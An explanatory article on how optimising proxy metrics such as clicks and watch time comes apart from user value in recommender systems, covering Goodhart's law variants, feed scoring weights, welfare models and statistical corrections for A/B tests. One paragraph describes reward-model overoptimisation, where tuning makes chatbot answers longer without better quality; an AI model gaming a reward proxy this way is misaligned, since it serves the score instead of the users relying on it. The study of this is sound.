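# How optimising a proxy metric separates it from quality in recommendation and engagement systems

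## How a metric comes apart from the goal it stands for

A recommender system is software that predicts how a user will respond to items, such as posts, videos or products, and orders the items by those predictions. Facebook, TikTok and YouTube use recommender systems to fill their feeds, and Amazon and Netflix use them to suggest purchases and films. The companies want users to be glad they came and to return, and they want the revenue that follows. Nobody can measure these outcomes when the software picks the next post, so engineers tune it to raise a number they can record, such as clicks or minutes watched. The number and the benefit to users may rise together for a while, but under harder tuning the number can keep rising while the benefit stalls or falls. This problem has several names in economics, education and machine learning, and the best known is Goodhart's law.

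### Goal, proxy and pressure

The *goal* is what a system's operators want it to deliver, such as lasting value to users, and they usually cannot measure it directly. A *proxy metric* is the measurable quantity that the system optimises instead. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) gives an example from YouTube, where Google took hours watched as a sign of how happy people were with the videos.

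Most proxies in feeds measure *engagement*, meaning recorded user behaviour such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and viewing time. These measures are attractive because they give fast feedback. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* explains that a platform gets this feedback on every post it shows, while nobody has a good way to connect the choice of one post to its long-term effects. But the measures don't record why a user reacted. A feed favours posts that a user will react to, and eNCA's *Amusing or addictive?* (2026) points out that these include posts that annoy as well as posts that please. Still, the same article cites a 2025 survey of over 6,000 people in six countries, in which only one in five would have switched off personalised recommendations if they could.

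The *discrepancy* of an option is the proxy's value minus the goal's value, with both on the same scale. If a feed scores a post at 8 out of 10 and the post is worth 5 to the reader, the discrepancy is 3. A discrepancy of 3 on every post would not change the ranking. But when the discrepancy varies from post to post, a system that picks high-scoring posts selects for large discrepancies as well as real value.

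*Optimisation pressure* is how strongly a system selects for high proxy values. It can be roughly measured by the share of candidates the system discards. A feed choosing from 500 posts discards half of them if it shows the top 250, and 98 per cent if it shows the top 10. A *constraint* is a limit that applies regardless of the score, such as a cap of two posts per account. A *weak constraint* still lets the optimiser sacrifice qualities the proxy doesn't measure. The cap, for instance, does nothing to keep posts accurate.

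*Decoupling* occurs when optimising a proxy removes or reverses its relation to the goal. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the metric further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of discrepancies between metric and goal, meaning how common extreme discrepancies are.

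### How a feed ranks posts

A recommender works in four steps, starting with gathering candidates. A large platform has far too many posts to score each one for each user, so a fast and fairly crude filter cuts them to a few hundred. On X, formerly Twitter, some candidates come from accounts the user follows and others from the rest of the site.

Next, a trained model predicts how likely the user is to take each of several actions on each candidate post, such as liking, commenting or sharing, based on how similar users responded to similar posts. The Knight First Amendment Institute estimates that a person who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years generates data on more than half a million videos. Even with this much data, the predictions are rough, and on most platforms users engage with fewer than one in a hundred of the posts that the system recommends.

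In the third step the system multiplies each predicted probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a comment × probability of a comment) + …

People choose the weights; staff at Facebook, for example, set them by hand. The system sorts the candidates by score, with some adjustments, such as keeping one account from filling the feed. Finally, the user responds or scrolls past, and engineers retrain the model on those responses.

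Suppose two posts compete for the top place, and only likes and comments count.

| | Probability of a like | Probability of a comment | Score with weights 1 and 1 | Score with weights 1 and 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.94 |

With equal weights, post A ranks first. If a comment counts thirty times as much as a like, A scores 0.10 + 30 × 0.01 = 0.40 and B scores 0.04 + 30 × 0.03 = 0.94, so B ranks first. The order flips once the comment weight passes 3. Only the proxy has changed, since the users and posts are the same. The scores don't show which order is better, because a comment adds the same amount whether post B started a useful discussion or a quarrel.

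A weight of 30 is realistic. In 2023 Twitter became the first major platform to publish its formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports the weights, which former Facebook data scientist Jeff Allen found in the accompanying documentation. A retweet counted as much as 2 likes, a reply as much as 54, and a reply that drew a response from the post's author as much as 150. The company, now called X, released newer code in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). A model built on Grok, an AI language model, now makes the predictions, but X says the final score is still a weighted combination of them.

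### Goodhart's remark and Strathern's rewording

In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. The British economist Charles Goodhart later recalled the episode in an encyclopedia entry, reposted online as *Goodhart's law* (2018). Each country tended to choose the measure of money that had so far had the steadiest relation to incomes in cash terms, and hence to inflation. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". By his own account, this was a "humorous, throwaway line", and it rested on limited observation rather than deeper analysis.

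The more familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the audit of British universities. Strathern was drawing on Keith Hoskin, who had made the point in similar words a year earlier.

Goodhart claimed only that a relation between quantities tends to fail, whereas Strathern wrote about the measure itself and allowed no exceptions. Taken literally, Strathern's version is too strong, because selecting on an imperfect metric can still improve the goal. Neither version explains why the relation fails, which an operator needs to know to prevent the failure.

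### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses "Goodhart effect" for any case in which optimisation makes the statistical relation between goal and proxy collapse, and sorts these cases into four types by cause.

The simplest cause is noise. Its effect, called *regressional* Goodhart, occurs with any inexact metric. If the proxy equals the goal plus a random error that averages zero, posts with very high scores will tend to have both high value and a positive error. In a feed with several hundred candidates, the model overrates some posts and underrates others by chance, and the top ten will contain a disproportionate share of the overrated ones. Users still get better posts than a random draw would give them, but not as good as the scores indicate.

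An *extremal* effect arises when the relation between proxy and goal holds over the ordinary range but fails beyond it. Suppose a session of *t* minutes on a video feed gives the viewer a value of *t* − *t*²/120. Ten minutes are worth 9.2 and twenty are worth 16.7, which is close to a straight line, so an analyst with data only on short sessions could conclude that more viewing always means more value. But the value peaks at 30 after one hour and falls to zero after two. A system that lengthens sessions past an hour is overoptimising, because further gains in viewing time reduce the value to the viewer. In this example, the analyst's formula was too simple. In other cases, conditions themselves change at the extreme. For example, a viewer with a six-hour session may have fallen asleep with autoplay on.

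In the *causal* kind, the operator raises the metric directly, which breaks its correlation with the goal. Posts on subjects that matter to people may attract more comments and leave readers better off, because the subject causes both. If a product team adds a prompt to comment under every post, comments will rise, but the subjects will matter no more than before.

A closely related problem arises with chatbots, which developers often tune using a reward model, a second model that scores answers in place of human judges. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how informativeness could make answers both longer and better, so that the reward model learns to score longer answers higher and tuning then makes answers longer without improving them. The paper classes this as a causal effect, whereas Manheim and Garrabrant reserve that term for interventions and class selection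 on a misread correlation as regressional or extremal. The paper also predicts that causal and regressional effects will behave alike in its experiments, so a disappointing quality curve alone doesn't show which of them caused it.

*Adversarial* effects arise only when other people with their own aims are involved. Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by click-through rate, the share of viewers shown a video who click on it. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, clickbait thumbnails spread across the site, so YouTube switched to watch time. Clickbait thumbnails are an example of *exploitation*, which means changing content or behaviour to raise the proxy without a matching gain in the goal. Sometimes the operator's own incentive creates the exploiters. Manheim and Garrabrant recall the story, possibly a legend, of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed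 cobras. A platform that pays creators by the view runs a similar risk.

Real cases often mix the four. A misleading thumbnail is an uploader's trick, but it also raises click rates to a range where they no longer track interest in the video.

### Weak constraints and closed loops

An optimiser can sacrifice anything the proxy omits without lowering the score. If accuracy isn't part of the score and no rule protects it, a false post scoring 0.41 will always rank above a true one scoring 0.40. Loose limits make each of the four mechanisms worse. A larger pool of candidates contains more items that reach the top because their scores are too high by chance. Without a cap on session length, viewing can reach the range where more of it does harm. A team free to redesign the interface can artificially increase the number of comments, and creators will exploit any gaps in the content rules.

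The fourth step of ranking, retraining on responses, creates a *feedback loop*, in which a system's outputs change the data or behaviour from which it later learns. Users can respond only to what the system has shown them, and they pay most attention to the top of the list, whatever is there. A post that reached first place by luck will collect clicks because of its position, and the next model will train on those clicks as though they reflected the post's quality. Overlong sessions and prompted comments enter the training data in the same way, while creators copy whatever the feed has just promoted. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) argue in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* that even small distortions compound over time in such a loop. Random errors normally average out as data accumulates, but here more data can entrench them. The size of these effects on real platforms is harder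 to establish. The Knight First Amendment Institute judged that researchers were not close to being able to observe the loops fully, because methods were immature and platforms gave them too little access.

Anyone running or judging such a system does best to start with the choice of proxy and whether it tracks the goal at all. When tuning produces a gain, the next step is to estimate how much of it is noise, because that affects how far to optimise. Anything the metric leaves out then needs its own limits. Operators need plans for exploiters and self-reinforcing loops before launch, since both set in once the system is live. They also need to test regularly whether the live system still serves its users. The operators of Facebook's feed after 2018 and ChatGPT in 2025 had to work out what had gone wrong. Repairing a system may mean changing what it ranks by, within the limits that courts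 and legislators set.

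## Choosing a proxy and checking that it tracks the goal

An operator usually chooses among clicks, watch time, return visits, retention and survey answers. Clicks are available soonest but are among the weakest indicators of lasting value. Retention, the share of users who are still active or subscribed some weeks or months later, is a better indicator, but it takes that long to measure and small improvements in it are hard to detect.

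### What each measure records

| Measure | What it records | Speed and cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | A title or thumbnail drew the user in | Seconds, almost free | Whether the item kept its promise |
| Watch time | How long the user stayed with an item | Minutes, almost free | Whether the user was glad to have stayed |
| Return visits | The user opened the service again | Days, cheap | Whether value or impulse brought the user back |
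| Retention | The user is still active or subscribed | Weeks to months, cheap to log but expensive to test | Which items made the difference |
| Survey answers | What users say about an item or the service | Days, costly for each answer | Most items and most users |

The first four measures show *revealed preferences*, which are what users' behaviour suggests they want. Surveys collect *stated preferences*, which are what users say they want.

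*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. Participants had found that engagement better predicts later retention when it takes more time, effort or intent. For example, a long comment is a better predictor than a short one, and a bookmark is a better predictor than a quick tap.

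Retention is hard to use in an A/B test, an experiment that randomly gives some users a new version and others the old one. Most companies end these tests within two weeks, but a change to a social media feed can take about a month to reach half its eventual effect on daily active users. That estimate comes from *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which gathered the experience of 26 experts, most of them from industry. The vast majority of changes to a digital subscription service also affect retention so little that only very large experiments can detect it, writes Chou (2026) of Netflix in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*.

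Platforms can use surveys to ask users about value directly, but surveys reach few people. Platforms show them to a small random sample, which prevents the heaviest users from dominating the data as they dominate clicks. Many platforms then train a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that such predictions typically have a correlation of about 0.2 with real answers, so they account for roughly 4 per cent of the variation. Questions about overall satisfaction are even less practical for everyday decisions, because changes in ranking seldom shift the answers enough for a normal experiment to detect.

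### YouTube's switch from clicks to watch time

In 2012, YouTube adopted a ranking that combined watch time with clicks. Viewers who click on a clickbait thumbnail tend to leave quickly, so clickbait gets clicks but little watch time. YouTube later reported that clicks dropped at first but retention rose in the long run. On that evidence, the new proxy was better than the old one.

Watch time still did not capture why people kept watching. Thomas and Uminsky cite a criticism from Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, that the metric favoured conspiracy theories because viewers who believe the rest of the media is lying stay on YouTube. His criticism is about incentives and does not show how much viewing was of this kind.

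Firmer evidence comes from an experiment in which YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. It compared the results with a *holdout*, a randomly chosen group that kept the old ranking. Watch time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but after three months it was above the holdout's. So watch time over a few weeks did not predict even watch time over a few months.

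Microsoft encountered a similar problem when it deliberately made Bing's search results worse for some users. Those users put more effort into rewording their searches, which an engagement metric could count as a gain, and their return visits became less frequent only gradually.

### How engagement can rise while welfare falls

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of people who stay on a platform longer than they want to. The platform wants to maximise users' welfare but sees only their behaviour. Each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and only the reflective self's interests count as welfare.

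The user takes in one item after another. While the reflective self is still interested, an item is worth *v* to it on average. Each item also takes time that the user could have spent on something else, worth *W*. After each item, the reflective self wants another with probability *q*, called the *span*, so it wants 1/(1 − *q*) items on average.

The impulsive self reacts faster. With probability *p*, which the paper calls *moreishness*, an item hooks it, and the user moves on to the next item without thinking. So once the reflective self has had enough, the session runs on for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each of these costs *W* and gives nothing back. Adding the two phases gives:

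expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected welfare = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and it stays away if expected welfare is negative. Suppose *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8, so that the user wants five items, and suppose the platform gradually picks content that is harder to stop consuming.

| Moreishness *p* | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Welfare |
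|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | user stays away | user stays away | 0 | 0 |

Session length doubles while welfare falls to zero. At the next step the user quits, and the platform has no warning because engagement has been rising for a long time.

If a platform raises the span to 0.875 and keeps moreishness at zero, sessions again grow from five items to eight, but welfare rises to 8 instead of falling to 2. An analyst can't tell from session length alone which of the two has happened.

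Moreish content isn't always bad for users, since it may also be more enjoyable. If *v* in the example rises with moreishness, as 2 + *p*, welfare climbs from 5 to about 6.5 at *p* = 0.55, then drops to zero at about *p* = 0.9. Sessions lengthen throughout, from 5 items to 6.2 at the welfare peak and 14.5 when welfare reaches zero, so engagement is a good guide to welfare only up to the peak.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that engagement-maximising content can give users less than the best available welfare for only two reasons. It may be more moreish than the content that is best for users, or it may have a longer span and a lower value, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. If none of the available content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value, maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare.

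A platform can't tell which situation it is in from session lengths alone, but it could ask users how long they had wanted to stay. If they wanted five items and took eight, the three extra items give *p*/(1 − *p*) = 3, so moreishness is 0.75. This measure is useful for diagnosis but not as a target, because people who never visit have no unwanted time.

A platform could also ask users how satisfied they are after sessions of different lengths. Satisfaction that rises with length and then falls suggests content that is valuable but also very moreish. A curve that only rises doesn't rule out a loss of value. In the row for *p* = 0.75, longer sessions are more satisfying than shorter ones because the span is still higher than the moreishness, yet the average visit has lost three fifths of its value.

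User behaviour can also suggest that content is moreish, meaning that it keeps people watching on impulse. Longer sessions combined with fewer active users are one sign, because the people who leave are those with better things to do. Suggested breaks give users a chance to reflect, so if many leave right after a break, they had probably stayed on impulse. Autoplay has the opposite effect, so if it lengthens viewing of celebrity gossip far more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

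The paper doesn't fit the model to data from a real platform, and it assumes that users correctly predict what a visit will be worth to them. People who underestimate how long they will stay may keep coming back even when their visits leave them worse off, and then the number of active users would not fall when it should.

### Inferring value from return visits

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, find the all-or-nothing choice between visiting and quitting unrealistic, since people can also come more or less often. The four researchers, all at Meta, propose to infer value from the timing of visits. They assume that every visit makes further visits more likely for a while, partly through impulse and partly through the value the user got from it, and that the effect of impulse fades faster:

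visit rate = base rate + sum over past visits of (*a*₁*b*₁e^(−*b*₁*s*) + *a*₂*b*₂e^(−*b*₂*s*))

Here *s* is the time since a past visit, and *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the average numbers of extra visits it triggers through impulse and through value. These effects fade at rates *b*₁ and *b*₂, which are 4 and 1 in the main simulations. After one unit of time, the impulse effect has fallen to 2 per cent of its initial strength and the value effect to 37 per cent. A short burst of visits therefore indicates impulse, while a lasting increase indicates value.

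The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, enough data on visits will reveal both impulse and value, which would let a platform rank items by value alone. In simulations, ranking by estimated value reached the highest possible welfare. Ranking by impulse and value combined, the stand-in for engagement, achieved only about half as much when the two were even slightly negatively correlated.

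These results come from synthetic data generated with the same model, so they show that the method works if its assumptions hold. One assumption is that what users see doesn't depend on when they visited before, which is doubtful for any feed that updates in response to their behaviour. The method also fails if impulse and value fade at the same speed, and it leaves out long-term addiction, in which people keep returning whatever their experience. A platform can't just count daily active users instead, because enough impulse can raise that number too, as Agarwal and colleagues point out.

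### Why a correlation across users can mislead

Checking whether users who score high on a candidate proxy also stay longer is easy but often misleading. Mårten Schultzberg, a data scientist at Spotify, gives the example of likes in *When Proxy Metrics Break*. Likes seem a reasonable sign of retention because a listener who likes a song probably intends to play it again, but a team can also raise likes with a bigger button or an animation. Schultzberg has seen teams lift a proxy by 20 per cent and later find that the long-term metric had barely moved.

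Take an invented music app where half the users are enthusiasts and half are casual listeners. The team tests a larger like button.

| | Likes a month, old button | Likes a month, new button | Still subscribed after six months, either button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 20 | 23 | 90% |
| Casual listeners | 5 | 8 | 60% |

Across users, 15 extra likes go with 30 extra percentage points of retention, or 2 points per like. The new, bigger button adds 3 likes per user, so an analyst who trusts this relation will expect average retention to rise from 75 to 81 per cent. It stays at 75, because love of music causes both likes and retention, and the button doesn't change how much users love music. This is the causal kind of Goodhart effect. Repeating the check after the launch would not expose the mistake, since enthusiasts still like 15 more songs than casual listeners and still stay longer.

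More elaborate statistics may not solve the problem. The radio service Pandora ran a 21-month experiment on the number of adverts, which let it compare the true long-term effects with estimates from ordinary user data. Sigerson and colleagues report that a range of methods, including ones with detailed controls for differences between users, often gave biased estimates and sometimes got the direction of the effect wrong.

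### Comparing effects across past experiments

A better check uses the operator's past experiments. For each one, the analyst compares the *treatment effect* (the average difference the change made) on the proxy with the effect on the goal, or on the best long-term measure of the goal. If changes that raised likes also tended to raise retention, and in a similar ratio across experiments, likes are a useful proxy for changes of that kind.

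There is a catch, because each estimated effect contains noise and the same users supply both numbers. If chance puts a few more enthusiasts in the group with the new version, that group will show more likes and also higher retention. With *n* users in each group:

covariance of estimated effects = covariance of true effects + (2/*n*) × covariance across users

Suppose the music app's past experiments had 10,000 users per group and none of them changed retention. Suppose also, for simplicity, that all enthusiasts behave alike, and so do all casual listeners. Likes then lie 7.5 above or below the average and retention 15 points above or below it, so the covariance across users is 7.5 × 15 = 112.5. Noise therefore adds 2 × 112.5/10,000 = 0.0225 to the covariance of the measured effects, and 2 × 7.5²/10,000 = 0.01125 to the variance of the measured effects on likes. If real differences between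 the experiments add another 0.01125, the total variance is 0.0225. A line fitted through the experiments will then have a slope of 0.0225/0.0225, or 1 point of retention per like, although the true slope is zero. Subtracting the noise's contribution from the covariance corrects the slope to zero.

In *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024) developed this correction and applied it to 96 comparisons at Netflix. When they cut each experiment to a million users, the slope between a short-term and a long-term metric was about 50 per cent steeper than with 15 million, so noise matters even in experiments that large. The correction typically removed about 63 per cent of the bias. They measured this against the corrected estimate from the full experiments, so the test isn't fully independent. Noise can even hide a negative relation.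 In their example, clicks and purchases may be positively correlated across users even when making titles more like clickbait raises clicks and reduces purchases.

A team without specialist statisticians can use two simpler techniques. The first is to randomly reshuffle which users count as having received the change. Any relation between the metrics that remains must come from noise. The second is to split each experiment's users into two halves and measure the effect on the proxy in one half and on the goal in the other. The true effects are the same in both halves but the noise is independent, so the noise no longer creates a false slope.

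Approving a proxy takes more than a slope. *PROXIMA* (2026), a method for scoring proxies, sets three conditions: effects on the proxy and the long-term outcome must correlate across experiments, the proxy must usually lead to the same launch decision as the outcome, and both of these must hold in every segment of users. In *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025), Netflix researchers used 123 past tests to compare a new proxy with the existing one by the decisions each led to. Netflix then adopted the new proxy and later computed it for 257 tests.

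A relationship between a proxy and the goal found in past experiments with notifications may not hold for changes to ranking. It can also stop holding once a team exploits it. One workshop participant imagined a company that finds that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, and then sends everyone a notification every seven days. Many companies also have too few long experiments to learn from. They usually stop obviously bad ones early, so they know less about how a proxy behaves when a change does harm.

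When a team has little history, the best available proxy is often an early measurement of the goal metric itself. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95 per cent of the time. Participants in the workshop agreed that effects seldom change sign over time, but named changes to content quality as an exception. For example, after Facebook began to send only relevant notifications, time spent fell at first but was higher than in the comparison group a year later. A team that works on quality should therefore trust early results less than a team that adjusts a layout.

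When an experiment measures both the proxy and the goal, Chou recommends combining them. The goal should get more weight in larger experiments, and the proxy should get more weight if effects on the proxy have closely tracked effects on the goal in past experiments.

### The platforms' case for engagement

Platforms have evidence that ranking by engagement keeps people coming back. Several platforms represented at a workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues have kept some users on roughly chronological feeds for months or years. Those users spent much less time on the service and were less likely to stay. In a three-month trial of such feeds in 2020, time spent fell by 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram. The normal feeds in these comparisons also used other signals, such as quality scores, so the whole difference can't be attributed to engagement.

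In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) modelled how two million American Netflix users chose among about 7,000 films and series, then simulated simpler recommenders. In the simulations, engagement fell by 4 per cent with the type of algorithm Netflix used a decade earlier, by 12 per cent if everyone saw the most popular titles, and by 16 per cent with random recommendations. The researchers checked the model with an experiment that randomly showed some categories more or less often. The model's predictions of which titles people would switch to had a correlation of 0.86 with the switches they made.

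The study also tests whether people simply watch whatever is at the top. The researchers compared how likely a title's intended audience was to watch it when it was recommended with how likely an average user was to watch it without a recommendation. Existing taste explained 51 per cent of the difference, targeting people who respond especially strongly to the recommendation explained 42 per cent, and exposure alone explained only 7 per cent.

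Zielnicki and colleagues treat engagement and variety as strong proxies for the value of recommendations to the company, because both correlate with long-term satisfaction and retention. They say higher retention should also reflect greater user welfare, but they make no precise claims about value to users, because their model doesn't establish why a recommendation makes people watch. A recommender could target the impulsive self that Kleinberg and colleagues describe just as well. Five of the six authors worked for Netflix and hold a financial stake in it, and the sixth was a paid contractor.

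Netflix is also a favourable case for using retention as a proxy, because its subscribers have to keep paying to stay and can cancel. Users of a free feed can return every day without deciding whether it is worth paying for. Operators of free feeds therefore have more need to ask users directly what they prefer, as audits that compare engagement rankings with stated preferences do.

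## Estimating how much of a measured gain is noise

Because of the regressional Goodhart effect, error usually inflates the highest score among the options tested. Some of this error is sampling noise, which shrinks as more users take part in the test. The rest is a lasting gap between the proxy and the goal, which more data does not reduce. For example, a misleading thumbnail will attract clicks in every test, however large.

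### The optimiser's curse

Suppose a team compares three options that are all worth zero. Each estimate is right on average but has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will average 0.85, so the team should expect the winning option to fall short of its estimate by 0.85. Smith and Winkler (2006) gave this example in *The Optimizer's Curse* and named the effect.

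The curse weakens as the options' true values move further apart. When they lie one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, and the team picks the best option 73 per cent of the time. At three standard deviations, the figures are 0.07 and 98 per cent. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) fixed a simulation error that had led the original paper to give the disappointment at one standard deviation as 0.22. Estimates for mature products are especially prone to the curse because most proposed changes are worth about as much as the current version.

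### How much to discount a score

Let *G* be an option's value for the goal, *D* the discrepancy and *M* = *G* + *D* the proxy score, all measured from their averages. Suppose *G* and *D* are independent and normally distributed. The best prediction of *G* from *M* is then a straight line, whose slope is the covariance of *G* and *M* divided by the variance of *M*. Because *D* is independent of *G*, that covariance is just the variance of *G*:

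expected *G* = *M* × variance of *G* / (variance of *G* + variance of *D*)

This fraction is also the square of *ρ*, the correlation between proxy and goal, so the expected value of an option is *ρ*² times its score.

If quality and noise both have a variance of 1, *ρ*² is 0.5 and the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. On average, the highest of 1,000 normal draws is about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score is about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6 above the mean. The option with that score has an expected quality of about 2.3 above the mean, so half the apparent gain is noise.

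| Options compared | Top proxy score | Expected value of that option | Value of the best option available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

Noise makes up half the top score in every row. Users still gain from a wider search, but only half the measured amount.

### Shrinking the results of A/B tests

Companies often launch the versions that did best in A/B tests and then report the gains measured in those same tests. These gains are too high on average, a bias known as the *winner's curse*. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, by Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues at Meta (2026), describes how the company deals with this bias. The bias is larger when the test is noisier or the launch threshold is higher, and smaller when the true effect is large.

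*Shrinkage* reduces the bias by pulling each measured effect towards zero:

shrunk effect = measured effect × *τ* / (*τ* + *s*²)

Here *s* is the test's standard error and *τ* is the variance of true effects. The discount is the same as before, with sampling noise as the discrepancy. A team can estimate *τ* from past experiments by subtracting the average squared standard error from the variance of the measured effects.

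Smith and Winkler recommended ranking options by adjusted estimates of this kind. The adjustment can change which option ranks first when some tests are noisier than others. Suppose *τ* is 1, version A shows a gain of 3 with *s*² = 2, and version B shows a gain of 2 with *s*² = 0.25. A's estimate shrinks to 3 × 1/3 = 1 and B's to 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, so B is the better choice.

Using one *τ* for every test can be too harsh on rare big successes. The method from Mudd and colleagues replaces *τ* in the formula with a quarter of (measured effect² + *τ*), so that very large effects hardly shrink. With *τ* and *s*² both equal to 1, the results are:

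| Measured effect | After ordinary shrinkage | After Meta's method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 9.6 |

In simulations and on data from two parts of Meta's business, this method left less bias than the alternatives. Trusting extreme results makes sense when sampling noise is the only problem, because averages over many users have nearly normal errors, which almost never reach ten standard deviations. Trusting them would be a mistake if the proxy itself could be very wrong about a few options.

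Some decisions don't need a correction for noise. Suppose version A truly adds 1.0 and version B adds 0.8, but a test measures 0.9 for A and 1.3 for B. The team launches B and overestimates its gain by 0.5, but loses only 0.2 by not launching A. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) found in simulations that launching the version with the highest measured result was the best way to keep this loss small. Corrections matter more when a team has to forecast how much the winner will add.

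For such forecasts, the uncorrected estimate did best when the versions differed greatly, and *cross-fitting* did best when they were similar. Cross-fitting uses one part of the data to choose the winner and another to estimate its effect, then swaps the parts and averages the results. But corrections can make an estimate less precise, so a team may no longer be able to tell whether the new version beats the current one.

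### Re-running winners and adding up launches

The most direct check is to run the winning test again on new users and report only the second result. If the first result was partly luck, there is no reason to expect the same luck again. Mudd and colleagues consider large-scale replication prohibitively expensive, so a team might reserve it for costly launches or those with unusually large reported gains.

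The team also needs to count every repeat, because if it tests one change several times and keeps only the successful runs, the bias returns and ordinary shrinkage can't fully remove it. Even when every repeat is counted, repeating the test won't reveal that a thumbnail is misleading, because the thumbnail will raise the metric again.

Small errors also build up when a team adds up the gains from its launches. Suppose it tests 200 changes in a year. The true effects on watch time average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.1 per cent, and each test has a standard error of 0.1 per cent. The team launches every change with a measured gain above 0.196 per cent, a common threshold for statistical significance. About 17 changes pass. Their measured gains total 4.3 per cent, but their true effects total only about 2.2 per cent. *MUSE* (2025), a paper on designing experiments, credits Lee and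 Shen (2018) with studying this inflation and proposing a correction.

A holdout that receives none of the changes provides an independent check on the total, if it is large enough and runs long enough. If the holdout comparison also shows a gain of about 2.2 per cent, the shrinkage was about right. A smaller gain means the shrinkage was too weak or some effects overlapped or faded. The team should also compare retention and survey answers between the two groups, since watch time is only a proxy.

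### Why the tail of the discrepancy matters

Stricter selection always brings users some benefit when everything is normally distributed, but it may not with other distributions. El-Mhamdi and Hoang study systems that keep only the top fraction of options by proxy score. In the weak form of Goodhart's law, the correlation between proxy and goal disappears among the remaining options, and in the strong form it becomes negative.

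When the discrepancies are normally distributed, the correlation among the top options falls to zero extremely slowly, and their average value keeps rising. Exponentially distributed discrepancies produce the weak form if the goal has a maximum. For example, suppose values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the discrepancies average 0.1. Once the cut-off passes 1, the average value of the selected options stays at 0.90, and raising the cut-off further only selects for larger discrepancies.

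The strong form can appear when discrepancies follow a *power law*, a heavy-tailed distribution in which the frequency of a discrepancy of size *x* is proportional to a power of *x*, such as *x*^(−3.5). A low-value option needs a larger discrepancy to pass the cut-off. Under a power law, the larger the discrepancy needed, the more the discrepancies that pass exceed it on average, so the low-value options that pass have higher average scores. With an exponent of −3.5 and a cut-off of 10, options worth 0 that pass have an average score of 16.7, compared with 16.0 for those worth 1.

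The next table uses this power law with a minimum discrepancy of 0.1 and values again spread evenly from 0 to 1. The overall correlation between proxy and goal is 0.89, which would look reassuring in most reports.

| Share of options kept | Average value |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.74 |
| 10% | 0.90 |
| 1% | 0.76 |
| 0.1% | 0.63 |

Value peaks when the system keeps about the top 10 per cent, and stricter selection lowers it. With the strictest selection, it falls back to 0.50, the same as choosing at random.

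El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed discrepancies: keep at least a fraction √(1/*ρ*² − 1) of the options, where *ρ* is the correlation between the proxy and quality. At a correlation of 0.9, this means keeping at least about the top 49 per cent, and at 0.99, at least 14 per cent. Selecting only the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995. A feed that shows 10 posts out of 500 keeps 2 per cent, which would require 0.9998.

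The rule is a rough guide because it ignores the exact shape of the tail. In the table's example, following it would mean keeping about half the options, although value keeps rising as the selection narrows to the top 10 per cent.

The rule does not hold for normally distributed noise. At a correlation of 0.9, the top 49 per cent of options are on average 0.73 standard deviations better than a random choice, while the top 1 per cent are 2.40 better. A team that applied the rule in this case would give up more than two thirds of the available gain.

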